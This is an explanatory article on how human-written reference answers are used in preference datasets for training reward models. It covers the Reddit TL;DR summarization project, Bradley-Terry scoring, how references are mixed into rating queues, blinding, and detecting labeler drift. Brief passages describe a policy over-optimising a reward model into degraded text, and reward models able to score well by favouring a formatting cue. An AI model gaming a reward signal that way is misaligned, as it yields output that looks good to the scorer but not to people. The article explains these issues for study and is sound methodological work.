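# Human-written reference answers in preference comparison data

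## Preference comparisons and human reference answers

A human reference answer, or reference output, is a person's written answer to a prompt, which developers keep unchanged so they can compare successive models against it. Some sets of preference data include these references. Preference data records which of two answers people judged better, and developers use it to train and evaluate language models. Both answers in a pair can come from a model, and often do, so human references are optional, and including them has drawbacks as well as uses.

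*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets a Reddit user's summary of his own post beside summaries from the paper's models. In the post, on a dating-advice forum, a 20-year-old man says he is going on his first ever date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, he is nervous and excited, and he would like tips. His own summary, or TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), serves as the reference. It begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and what to do. The best model's summary begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", asks for tips, and mentions the nerves.

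A labeler is paid to judge which summary is better, and that judgment is called a preference comparison. Here the choice is not obvious. The man's own summary is concise and sounds like him, but someone who had not read the post would probably conclude that he has just come out of a three-year relationship. The post mentions a girlfriend of three years only to explain that the two never went on actual dates. The model's summary avoids this confusion but uses some of its length on a "Thanks!".

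Most of what people know about references in preference data comes from the project behind this example, which OpenAI ran. The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for a reader who would see only the summary. The posts came from a public dataset of about 3 million, each with its author's TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues filtered these for subject, quality and length, which left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens, so that differences in length would not obscure differences in quality. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as labelers and paid them by the hour. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

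The researchers took care with the labelers because agreement between the two groups had been low in an earlier project. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had asked labelers to pick the best of four texts. On TL;DR summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the 2020 project, the team wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and gave labelers regular feedback. Labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which is the step where the three-year relationship would cause trouble. Then they marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. On a subset of these two-way choices, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of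 the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even careful people working from the same instructions disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments shaped by instructions, culture and time pressure, rather than ground truth like the answers in a mathematics dataset.

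### The training loop

Before any comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model to reproduce the TL;DRs. This gave them a first policy, the usual name for the model under training when one thinks of it as a source of sampled answers. Then the loop starts:

1. The researchers sample summaries of each post from the current policy and from other sources, the human references among them.
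2. Labelers compare the summaries in pairs.
3. The researchers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, so that summaries labelers chose get higher numbers than summaries they rejected.
4. The researchers optimize the policy by reinforcement learning: it writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

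After that they can sample from the improved policy and go round again.

In the fourth step the policy does not get the raw score. It gets

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model the policy started from. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on summaries to which the policy gives a much higher probability than the starting model did. It is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what it was trained on. With too little penalty the policy drifts toward text that scores well and reads terribly. OpenAI shows what this looks like for a post about taking up gymnastics at 28: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and it gets worse from there.

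The same weakness is why the loop is repeated. As the policy changes, its answers stop looking like those the labelers compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. How much this matters depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy with fresh comparisons collected throughout training and another with only the initial batch. For TL;DR summaries, labelers preferred the policy with fresh data 71% of the time. For the simpler task of continuing a passage in a positive tone, they preferred each policy equally often.

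Stiennon and colleagues admit that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions, with about 40 contractors. Most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and relatively few came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

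In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert treats preference training as one of three parts of a model's training after pretraining, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference training is used where no one can write a checker, which includes style and much of what people mean by a good answer.

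### From choices to scores

Labelers give choices, and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

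The gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring one wins. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Stiennon and colleagues applied this arithmetic to their own references. The TL;DRs they had filtered out scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, which makes the odds about 1.6 to 1 in favor of a kept TL;DR over a discarded one.

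To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. Suppose the reward model already puts the chosen answer ahead by 1. The loss is then $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, and the adjustment is small. If it puts the chosen answer behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31 and the push on the gap is 2.7 times as strong. Training on thousands of such pairs pulls the scores toward values under which the labelers' actual choices look likely.

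Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and found that the model overfit unless they fed it all the pairs from one prompt together. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a question-answering model with a web browser, kept ties in the data and treated each tied answer as having a 50% chance of being preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but still used the Bradley-Terry formula.

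The formula's score differences add up across comparisons, so two answers can be compared through a shared reference. If a policy's answer leads the reference by 1 and an older model's answer leads the same reference by 0.5, the predicted gap between them is 0.5. The policy's answer should then beat the older model's about 62% of the time, even if no labeler ever compared the two. Any fixed item used as a common opponent in this way, whether written by a human or a machine, is called an anchor. The prediction is only as good as the assumption that a single score per answer captures what labelers care about, which may not hold.

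The other property is that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Comparisons alone can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

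Preference labels don't record why a rater preferred one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity.

### Where references come from

The easiest references to collect are summaries published with the source text. A Reddit post comes with its author's TL;DR, and two standard datasets use similar summaries from news sites. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on those sites, and XSUM uses the bold opening sentence of BBC stories. Researchers can scrape hundreds of thousands of these summaries, none of which were written to serve as reference answers.

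Developers can instead ask their labelers to write answers. Ouyang and colleagues assembled about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations, which are contractor-written answers that show the behavior the developers want. The 19,578 comparisons that the *WebGPT* team released include human answers alongside the model's.

Researchers can also commission reference answers from professionals. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) hired six freelance writers after a trial round on five articles and paid them $4 per summary, each of which took 12 to 15 minutes. A more expensive example is *GDPval*, a test of AI models on office work from 44 occupations, for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. These professionals based the tasks on their own past work, and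 a task takes an expert about seven hours. Even with OpenAI's budget, this produced 1,320 tasks, roughly one for every 93 TL;DRs in the 2020 project.

The large quality gap between these kinds of reference has more to do with the intended reader than with carelessness. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers rated the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article above the highlights, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained part of the difference, but the copied sentences were still slightly ahead after adjusting for it. The researchers then read 143 of the comparisons themselves, including 20 in which labelers had favored the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point of the article, apparently because their author assumed the reader had already seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained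 information that was not in the article. They may have worked well as highlights on a web page, but a labeler asked whether they summarize the article will rightly mark them down.

Zhang and colleagues' work with freelancers shows that clear instructions and decent pay can fix many of the problems with scraped references. The freelancers were asked to write about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers judged 93% of their summaries faithful to the article, compared with 64% of the scraped references. The freelancers' summaries also scored higher on five-point scales for coherence (4.39 versus 3.59) and relevance (4.26 versus 3.45). The ratings come from separate rounds, so the exact differences are uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that the freelancers' summaries were better.

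Demonstrations by labelers presumably fall somewhere between. The writers know the instructions, which removes the highlights problem, but contractors must answer whatever prompt comes next and are rarely experts on it. People, including paid professionals, also do not always write what they would choose. One of Zhang and colleagues' freelancers paraphrased heavily when writing, but when judging later, picked a model's summaries, which were full of text copied from the article, 57% of the time.

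"Better than the human reference" therefore means little unless one knows who wrote the reference and under what conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that, despite its own result, its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the references were not of the highest possible quality. Scraped references are still used. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) paired model answers with real ones from an online platform. Its 100 annotators preferred the model's unadorned answer in 60.4% of comparisons but judged it the less human-looking of the two in 93.3%. They answered both questions on one screen, so their response to one may have influenced their response to the other. Some researchers have stopped using scraped text. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the poor references in news datasets with summaries from large language models, so the reference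 summaries it uses for comparison are no longer human-written.

### What a reference is for

Reference answers can serve four functions in preference data. If labelers keep comparing references with samples from the same unchanging old model, a shift in their choices is a sign that the labelers' standards have changed. The references' average score can set the zero point of the scale, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves open. The win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats the reference, lets developers measure changing models against a fixed baseline. Every comparison that includes a reference is also a training example, so references affect the reward model even if nobody added them for that purpose.

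Human reference answers can be reused with new judges and new AI systems. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the expert work from *GDPval* a year later, comparing it with output from new AI systems. The judge was a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

In papers on preference optimization, "reference model" and "reference policy" mean the frozen network in the penalty term above, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, which Rafailov and colleagues write as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model, which assigns a probability to any answer, is often confused with a reference output, which is a single text written by one person. In the 2020 project the two were related because the frozen model had learned to summarize by imitating the TL;DRs, but they don't have to be. When no fine-tuned starting model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference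 model on the answers labelers preferred, all of which may be machine-generated.

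## How reference answers are mixed into the rating queue

A developer who adds reference answers to a rating queue has to choose which model answers to compare them with and how often. Stiennon and colleagues report these choices in unusual detail, listing every pairing of sources used for each of their reward models and the number of labels for each pairing.

Their first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons. In 5,404 of them, a reference faced a summary from the project's first supervised baseline, a small model that had only learned to imitate TL;DRs. In the other 5,386, both summaries came from that baseline. Each later reward model trained on all the labels so far, so the mix shifted only as the team added new comparisons:

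| Reward model | Total comparisons | With a reference | Share with a reference | Share among newly added comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 5,404 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 41,914 | 21,033 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 47,145 | 23,689 | 50% | 51% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 28,242 | 44% | 26% |

(The pairings listed for the fourth reward model add up to 123 fewer comparisons than the 64,832 in the released dataset. The share is 44% with either total.)

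The second batch was built largely like the first but used a newer baseline, whose summaries were compared with the references 12,779 times and with each other 11,346 times. It also introduced best-of-N sampling, in which the researchers draw N summaries from a baseline, score them with a reward model and keep the top one. The third batch was small and included the first policy trained by reinforcement learning. The mix changed with the fourth reward model, when 8,665 of the 17,564 added comparisons were between two samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy (on-policy pairs). Two policies supplied nearly all of these, with 8,293 on-policy pairs, but their samples were compared with a reference only 423 times.

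The reference answers were mostly compared with weak answers. Over the whole dataset, 76% of the comparisons involving them were with answers from plain supervised baselines, 16% with best-of-N samples and 8% with answers from reinforcement-learning policies.

The team arrived at this mix without a systematic plan and thought a simpler scheme could probably have produced the same results. There is no reason to treat the 44% as a recommendation.

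References were the only source in the queue that labelers compared with all 20 policies in the list. This was useful, though perhaps accidental, because labelers saw only 18 of the 190 possible pairings among those policies. They never compared the first baseline with another model, so only the references link its summaries to those of other models. Most comparisons between policies therefore have to be indirect, using each policy's results against the references.

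### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Pairs with a reference also tend to be easier to judge. Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves about 80% of the time when comparing a reference summary with a sample from a supervised baseline, and about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from one reinforcement-learning policy. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the harder kind of pair to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easier kind. That range overstates the effect of the pairing because it also reflects differences in labeler proficiency.

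A rough calculation shows what the researchers' figures mean for label quality. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability $p$. Two judges then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 80% implies that $p$ is about 0.89, and agreement of 65% implies about 0.77. The share of wrong labels roughly doubles, from 11% to 23%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

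Filling the queue with easy pairs is inefficient because a predictable label teaches the reward model very little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a single label carries about the gap between two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. This product is 0.10 for the easy pairs and 0.175 for the hard ones, so a label on a hard pair carries 1.75 times as much information, provided that judges disagree because the answers are close and not because the judges are careless. Hard pairs also better match how the reward model is used. During reinforcement learning, it has to distinguish between samples from the current policy, and thousands of labels comparing an old baseline with a Reddit user's TL;DR may not help much with that.

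Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the trade-off on the same dataset, using pairs with more than one label. Agreement varied between pairs. All 22 people who judged two summaries of a post about dating a separated man picked the same one, while 22 people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a selection spread across agreement levels, and a random sample. The spread selection gave the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement pairs gave by far the least accurate.

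Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The spread selection tracked relevance best, with a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.51 for the high-agreement pairs. On factual consistency, the high-agreement pairs did better, at 0.75 against 0.35. The random sample, which took no planning, came first or second on all four qualities. Gooding and Mansoor sorted pairs by agreement and ignored whether a reference was present, and they describe the whole dataset as comparisons between generated summaries, which overlooks the 44% that include a reference. Their result supports mixing easy and hard pairs, but it doesn't show how many of the easy ones should contain a human answer.

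Stiennon and colleagues also found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but dropping them made the model worse. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair because it preferred more pairs to less noisy labels. The exception was a shared pool that made up 10–20% of each labeler's questions and let the team compare labelers.

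Some noise will remain whoever does the labeling. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about them, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days. They favored the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had chosen "much better". That filter is reasonable for a test set, but applying it to training data would discard most of the information about what separates two good answers.

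Similar answers can also make votes more one-sided. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models. But when they did pick a winner, they were more one-sided than Bradley-Terry scores predict. Based on how each model fares against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it wins 64.7%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details.

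This is a problem for a queue in which references are the main link between policies. If successive versions of one policy behave like related models in the Arena, subtracting their scores against the references will understate the newer version's lead. Direct comparisons between the two versions would show the larger lead. Bakshi and colleagues call the extension to reward models a hypothesis, since an Arena score applies to a model and a reward score to a single answer.

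The choice of pairs can matter a good deal even when the judge stays the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as the judge and changed only the rule for selecting the two answers. Training on random pairs raised a model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. Training on pairs selected by a rule named MaxMin raised it by 0.111, but slightly lowered the score on a test of instruction following.

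### Hiding who wrote what

Studies usually hide authorship by calling the answers A and B. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which compares three versions of a model, reshuffles the letters for every question and tells annotators in its instructions not to assume that A is always the same system. Hiding authorship and shuffling the order work well enough when every answer comes from a similar model, but they may not be enough when one answer is human-written, because annotators can recognize it whatever its letter. *Too Good to Be Real?* did both, and also asked annotators which answer looked more like the work of a real user.

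Asking raters to guess the source is worthwhile, but the guesses need careful reading. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 participants assessed plans of the kind that the US National Institutes of Health requires from researchers. One plan was written by a human, one by a GPT model and one by a Llama model. Fourteen participants correctly recognized the human plan, but only three recognized the GPT plan as machine-written, so participants took the GPT plan for human work more often than the human plan. They were also far more satisfied with the GPT plan, so perhaps "human-written" partly meant "competent" to them. A developer should look at the guesses for both sources before deciding that raters can tell them apart, because the guesses about the human plan alone would have suggested that blinding had failed.

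In the 2020 project, the grading criteria included one source cue (a surface feature that reveals who wrote an answer). Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to consider whether a summary was written in the same style as the post, which gave the post's own author an advantage. Style came last on their list of six criteria, so the advantage was probably small, but relabeling would not have removed it.

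### Position, length and formatting

If the reference always appears on the left, any habit of favoring the left will look like a preference for human writing. Random placement fixes this on average, and the labels can be checked for any remaining bias toward one side. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Across 40,476 samples, the mean was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Coding questions deviated most, with a mean of −0.128. They point out that an uneven assignment of models to positions could also shift the mean, so the check depends on how well the answers were shuffled.

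Length is harder to equalize. The 24-to-48-token limit on TL;DRs narrowed the range, but the models learned to write near the upper limit, which labelers tended to prefer. Any length filter also has to ignore which answer won, because a filter that uses the labels can create the preference it was meant to remove. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) filtered human-only pools of answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange by length and formatting without regard to preferences, and it dropped no answer for having a low preference score.

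Formatting can reveal the source or even the correct label. Wang and colleagues found that in the math questions of RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could do well on these questions by favoring boxed answers.

Developers can change the text or tell raters to ignore the differences. Stiennon and colleagues did both when they evaluated news summaries. Some models' outputs had lost their original capitalization, so the team converted all model outputs to lower case and then restored capitals by rule. It also told labelers to care less about flowing sentences, because the references were originally bullet points. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* relied only on instructions. It showed annotators raw formatting symbols, such as asterisks around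 bold words, and told them to disregard the symbols. That seems optimistic, and changing the text is safer where the formatting isn't part of the work. *Joules-to-GDP* converts expert and AI deliverables to a common representation before comparing them.

### Pairs or rankings

Developers can ask a labeler to rank a group of answers instead of comparing two. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If one answer is a reference, it appears in $K-1$ of those pairs, a share of $2/K$. One human answer in every group of four would have reproduced the half-and-half mix of the early summarization queue. In a group of nine, the share falls to 22%.

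The extra pairs add less information than the same number of independent comparisons, because some results follow from others. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A ranks above C without another judgment. Nine answers give 36 pairs but can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds about as much information as 18.5 independent yes-or-no choices.

Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings like these for InstructGPT, which makes it a precedent for ranking answers in groups, but the groups don't seem to have included human answers. The paper describes the ranked items as samples from the team's own models, and the contractors' demonstrations as a separate dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

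*GDPval* included human work among the deliverables to be ranked, but for evaluation rather than training. Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts two or more unlabeled deliverables for the same task and asked them to rank the work and give written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who compared Reddit summaries.

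Large groups of long answers are tiring to judge, so *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two. It is also one of the few recent open datasets documented as including human-written answers. People working for the data company Scale AI wrote 5.9% of the responses, and models wrote the rest. The two answers to a prompt always came from different sources, so about 12% of the pairs contain a human answer, or roughly 1,260 of 10,681 if later filtering did not change the proportions. At least three annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness and four other qualities. The same company supplied the writers and the annotators, so anyone copying this design should make sure that nobody rates their own work.

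Later work used no human-written answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took each response from one of 17 language models, and the more than 6,400 people who worked on the dataset only judged the responses. *AIR* (2025), a study of what makes preference data effective, uses no human writers or judges in its main setup. It collects eight answers to each prompt, four from the model being trained and four from other models, and a language model scores them from 0 to 9.

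## Detecting drift in labelers' standards

A labeling project can last for months, and its labelers may judge the same kind of answer differently at the end than at the start. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift. Standards shift gradually because new labelers join or experienced ones change with practice. If nobody notices, a policy can seem to improve when only the labelers' standards have changed, and the reward model learns from a mix of the old and new ones.

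The team's safeguard took little extra work. In most batches, labelers compared summaries from a supervised baseline with the human references, and the team recorded how often they preferred the references. A change in that rate would suggest that labelers' preferences were changing. In general the rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise". The team gives no figures with that statement, so it's worth working out how much drift the noise could have hidden.

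### Why the pair has to be frozen

Suppose one policy wins 55% of its comparisons with the references, and a month later its successor wins 62%. We can't tell from the two win rates alone whether the successor is better or labelers have come to care more about something that both policies do well.

A frozen pair, meaning two sources that don't change, such as an old model and the references, can help detect drift if labelers compare them again in every batch. If the old model won 40% of its comparisons with the references in both months, the successor has probably improved. If the old model went from 40% to 47%, the labelers have probably changed, because neither source has. In log-odds, 40% to 47% is about the same distance as 55% to 62%, so drift could explain the successor's whole gain.

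In Bradley-Terry terms, let $r_t(x,y)$ be the score that labelers in batch $t$ implicitly give to summary $y$ of post $x$. The baseline's win rate against the references is then

$$p_t = \text{average over posts of } \sigma\big(r_t(x, y_{\text{base}}) - r_t(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The summaries come from the same two sources in every batch. If the posts are also of the same kind, only chance or a change in $r_t$ can change $p_t$.

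In the 2020 project, "the supervised baseline" was several successive models. The first two account for most of the comparisons with references. Labelers also compared the references 438 times with a third baseline and 1,335 times with a fourth, as well as with some larger versions. When the baseline changes, a jump in the preference rate may come from the new model rather than from labelers' standards, so each baseline starts a new series of rates. Developers can link two series by having labelers judge both baselines in the same batch.

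### How many comparisons the check needs

To compare the win rate in two batches, a developer needs roughly this many comparisons in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates before and after the drift. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The table shows what the formula requires for a drift of 0.2 in log-odds:

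| Rate before | Rate after | Comparisons needed per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | about 1,600 |
| 80% | 83.0% | about 2,600 |
| 90% | 91.7% | about 4,700 |
| 95% | 95.9% | about 9,100 |

The drift is the same size in every row, but it barely changes a lopsided win rate. The best frozen pair is therefore closely matched, which is harder to arrange with human references once models nearly always beat them.

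The 2020 references were well suited to the check, since even a supervised model ten times the size of the usual baseline won only 43% of its comparisons with them. But the number of comparisons limits how small a shift the team could have detected. If it had spread the 12,779 comparisons with the second baseline evenly over ten batches, it could have reliably detected a shift of five or six percentage points between two batches. If it had split the 438 comparisons with the third baseline into two batches, it could have reliably detected only a shift of about 13 points or more. The reported stability is therefore decent evidence against a large drift but weak evidence against a small one.

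Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that judgments are independent, and labels from one person or one week tend to resemble each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanging models. Allowing for events that affected all votes in a given week raised the standard error of its main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18, as much as losing more than five sixths of the votes would.

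Reusing the exact same texts makes the check cheaper. When labelers judge the same two summaries of the same post in both batches, only the verdicts that flip count as evidence, and the required number falls to roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times \text{share of verdicts that flip}}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Labelers in the 2020 project agreed with one another 72% of the time. If 28% of verdicts change for reasons other than drift, detecting the move from 50% to 55% takes about 900 repeated items, compared with 1,600 when every post is new.

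Testing often also makes false alarms more likely. A developer who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied language-model judges and found that the usual rolling test, run again after every new observation, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

In Li's method, the current judge rescores a fixed set of human-labeled answers at regular intervals. A change in the product under evaluation can't affect these answers, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. The test works like a series of bets on which way the gap will move. A running total starts at 1, grows when a bet is right and shrinks when it's wrong. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. Li has to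 raise that threshold because the method involves several bets at once. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs, and detected the switch again on TL;DR summaries. The same kind of test would work for human labelers, although they are slower and noisier than a model judge.

### What the frozen pair misses

A frozen pair can only register drift on qualities in which its two answers differ. Suppose that labelers score a summary by adding up its qualities $f_k$, such as accuracy and brevity, each with a weight $w_k$. When the weights change by $\Delta w_k$, the gap between baseline and reference changes by

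$$\sum_k \Delta w_k \,\big[f_k(y_{\text{base}}) - f_k(y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

If the reference and the baseline are equally accurate on a post, labelers can start caring much more about accuracy without changing their verdict. The same labelers may now judge two reinforcement-learning policies quite differently if one makes more things up. Changes in labelers' standards can also cancel out, for instance when they give more weight both to accuracy, which favors the reference, and to coverage, which favors the baseline.

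Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay raters who became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points, so somebody watching only the final scores would have thought that the raters' standards were steady. Several frozen pairs that differ in different ways would therefore be safer than one.

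Standards can also rise for both answers at once. Arena voters may declare that both answers are bad, and Chen and colleagues found that on the same unchanged pair of models the share of such votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet from January to August 2024, voters who did pick a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Over the same months, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A check that recorded only winners would have found nothing. (It isn't guaranteed that winners stay stable. In the thinner data from 2023, the stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its starting level.)

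If labelers have to pick a winner, a standard that rises equally for both answers cancels out of the score difference, so it doesn't affect a Bradley-Terry reward model. But it does affect ratings on a scale and any rule that discards answers labelers call unacceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest asking labelers both to pick a winner and to judge separately whether each answer is acceptable.

Better models may well have made voters harsher, but the Arena data can't establish this. The models' average strength rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit equally well. Voters also weren't harsher right after seeing a strong model, so if seeing better responses raises labelers' standards, it seems to do so slowly.

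The frozen rate can change even when nobody's standards have, because new labelers may have different tastes from the people they replace. To tell the two apart, a developer can follow the labelers who worked on both batches and look at newcomers separately. Chen and colleagues did this and found both effects. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month when voters were compared with their own earlier votes, and among newcomers they rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. The study matched voters by network address, which is approximate, so a developer with named accounts can track individuals more accurately.

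A change in prompts can also cause a false alarm. If the posts become longer and the old baseline is bad at long posts, its win rate falls. A developer can avoid this by setting aside a pool of posts at the start and drawing every batch from it at random. A labeler who sees the same post again may remember the earlier verdict and repeat it, which makes the rate look stable even if the labeler would judge a new post differently. It's better to give repeated posts to a different labeler or to accept the larger sample that new posts require.

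### Drift and ordinary inconsistency

People are inconsistent even when their standards are steady. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human scores for model answers. In one, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences proved unreliable when participants judged the same pairs again three days later. A few reversals by one labeler are therefore poor evidence of drift. Drift shifts the average over a batch, where inconsistency in no particular direction mostly cancels out.

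This is also why a small set of repeated items can mislead. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators marked examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. The queue contained 80 hidden repeats, but this annotator changed only two of them to "annoying" and none the other way, far too few to show a trend.

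Other annotators drift within a single sitting, which comparing batch averages won't reveal. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from crowd workers who each labeled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. It selects three workers whose accuracy changed over the session, and two of them passed the attention checks. One was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Passing an attention check therefore doesn't rule out drift, but because the study picked these workers for their drift, they don't show how common it is.

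### Agreement with other people

Besides the frozen pair, Stiennon and colleagues used the shared pool of questions to check how often labelers agreed with one another. The researchers also did some of the comparisons themselves and measured how often each labeler agreed with them.

The shared pool is good at exposing one labeler who drifts away from the group, but if the whole group drifts together, agreement doesn't change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could cause this kind of shared drift. Prolonged strain might push many raters toward the same kind of answer, and collecting more labels wouldn't average that bias away. They propose an audit but haven't measured any such drift. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from safety labeling and content moderation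 rather than preference ranking.

Unlike the frozen pair, agreement with the researchers shows whether drift is an improvement. A change in the baseline's win rate may mean that labelers have become better at noticing misleading summaries. The team was trying to improve its labelers' judgments. It showed them their disagreements, held office hours for them and fired the lowest performers, so the steady win rate on the frozen pair is slightly odd. Perhaps labelers learned most during their initial training, or perhaps the pair wasn't sensitive to what they were learning.

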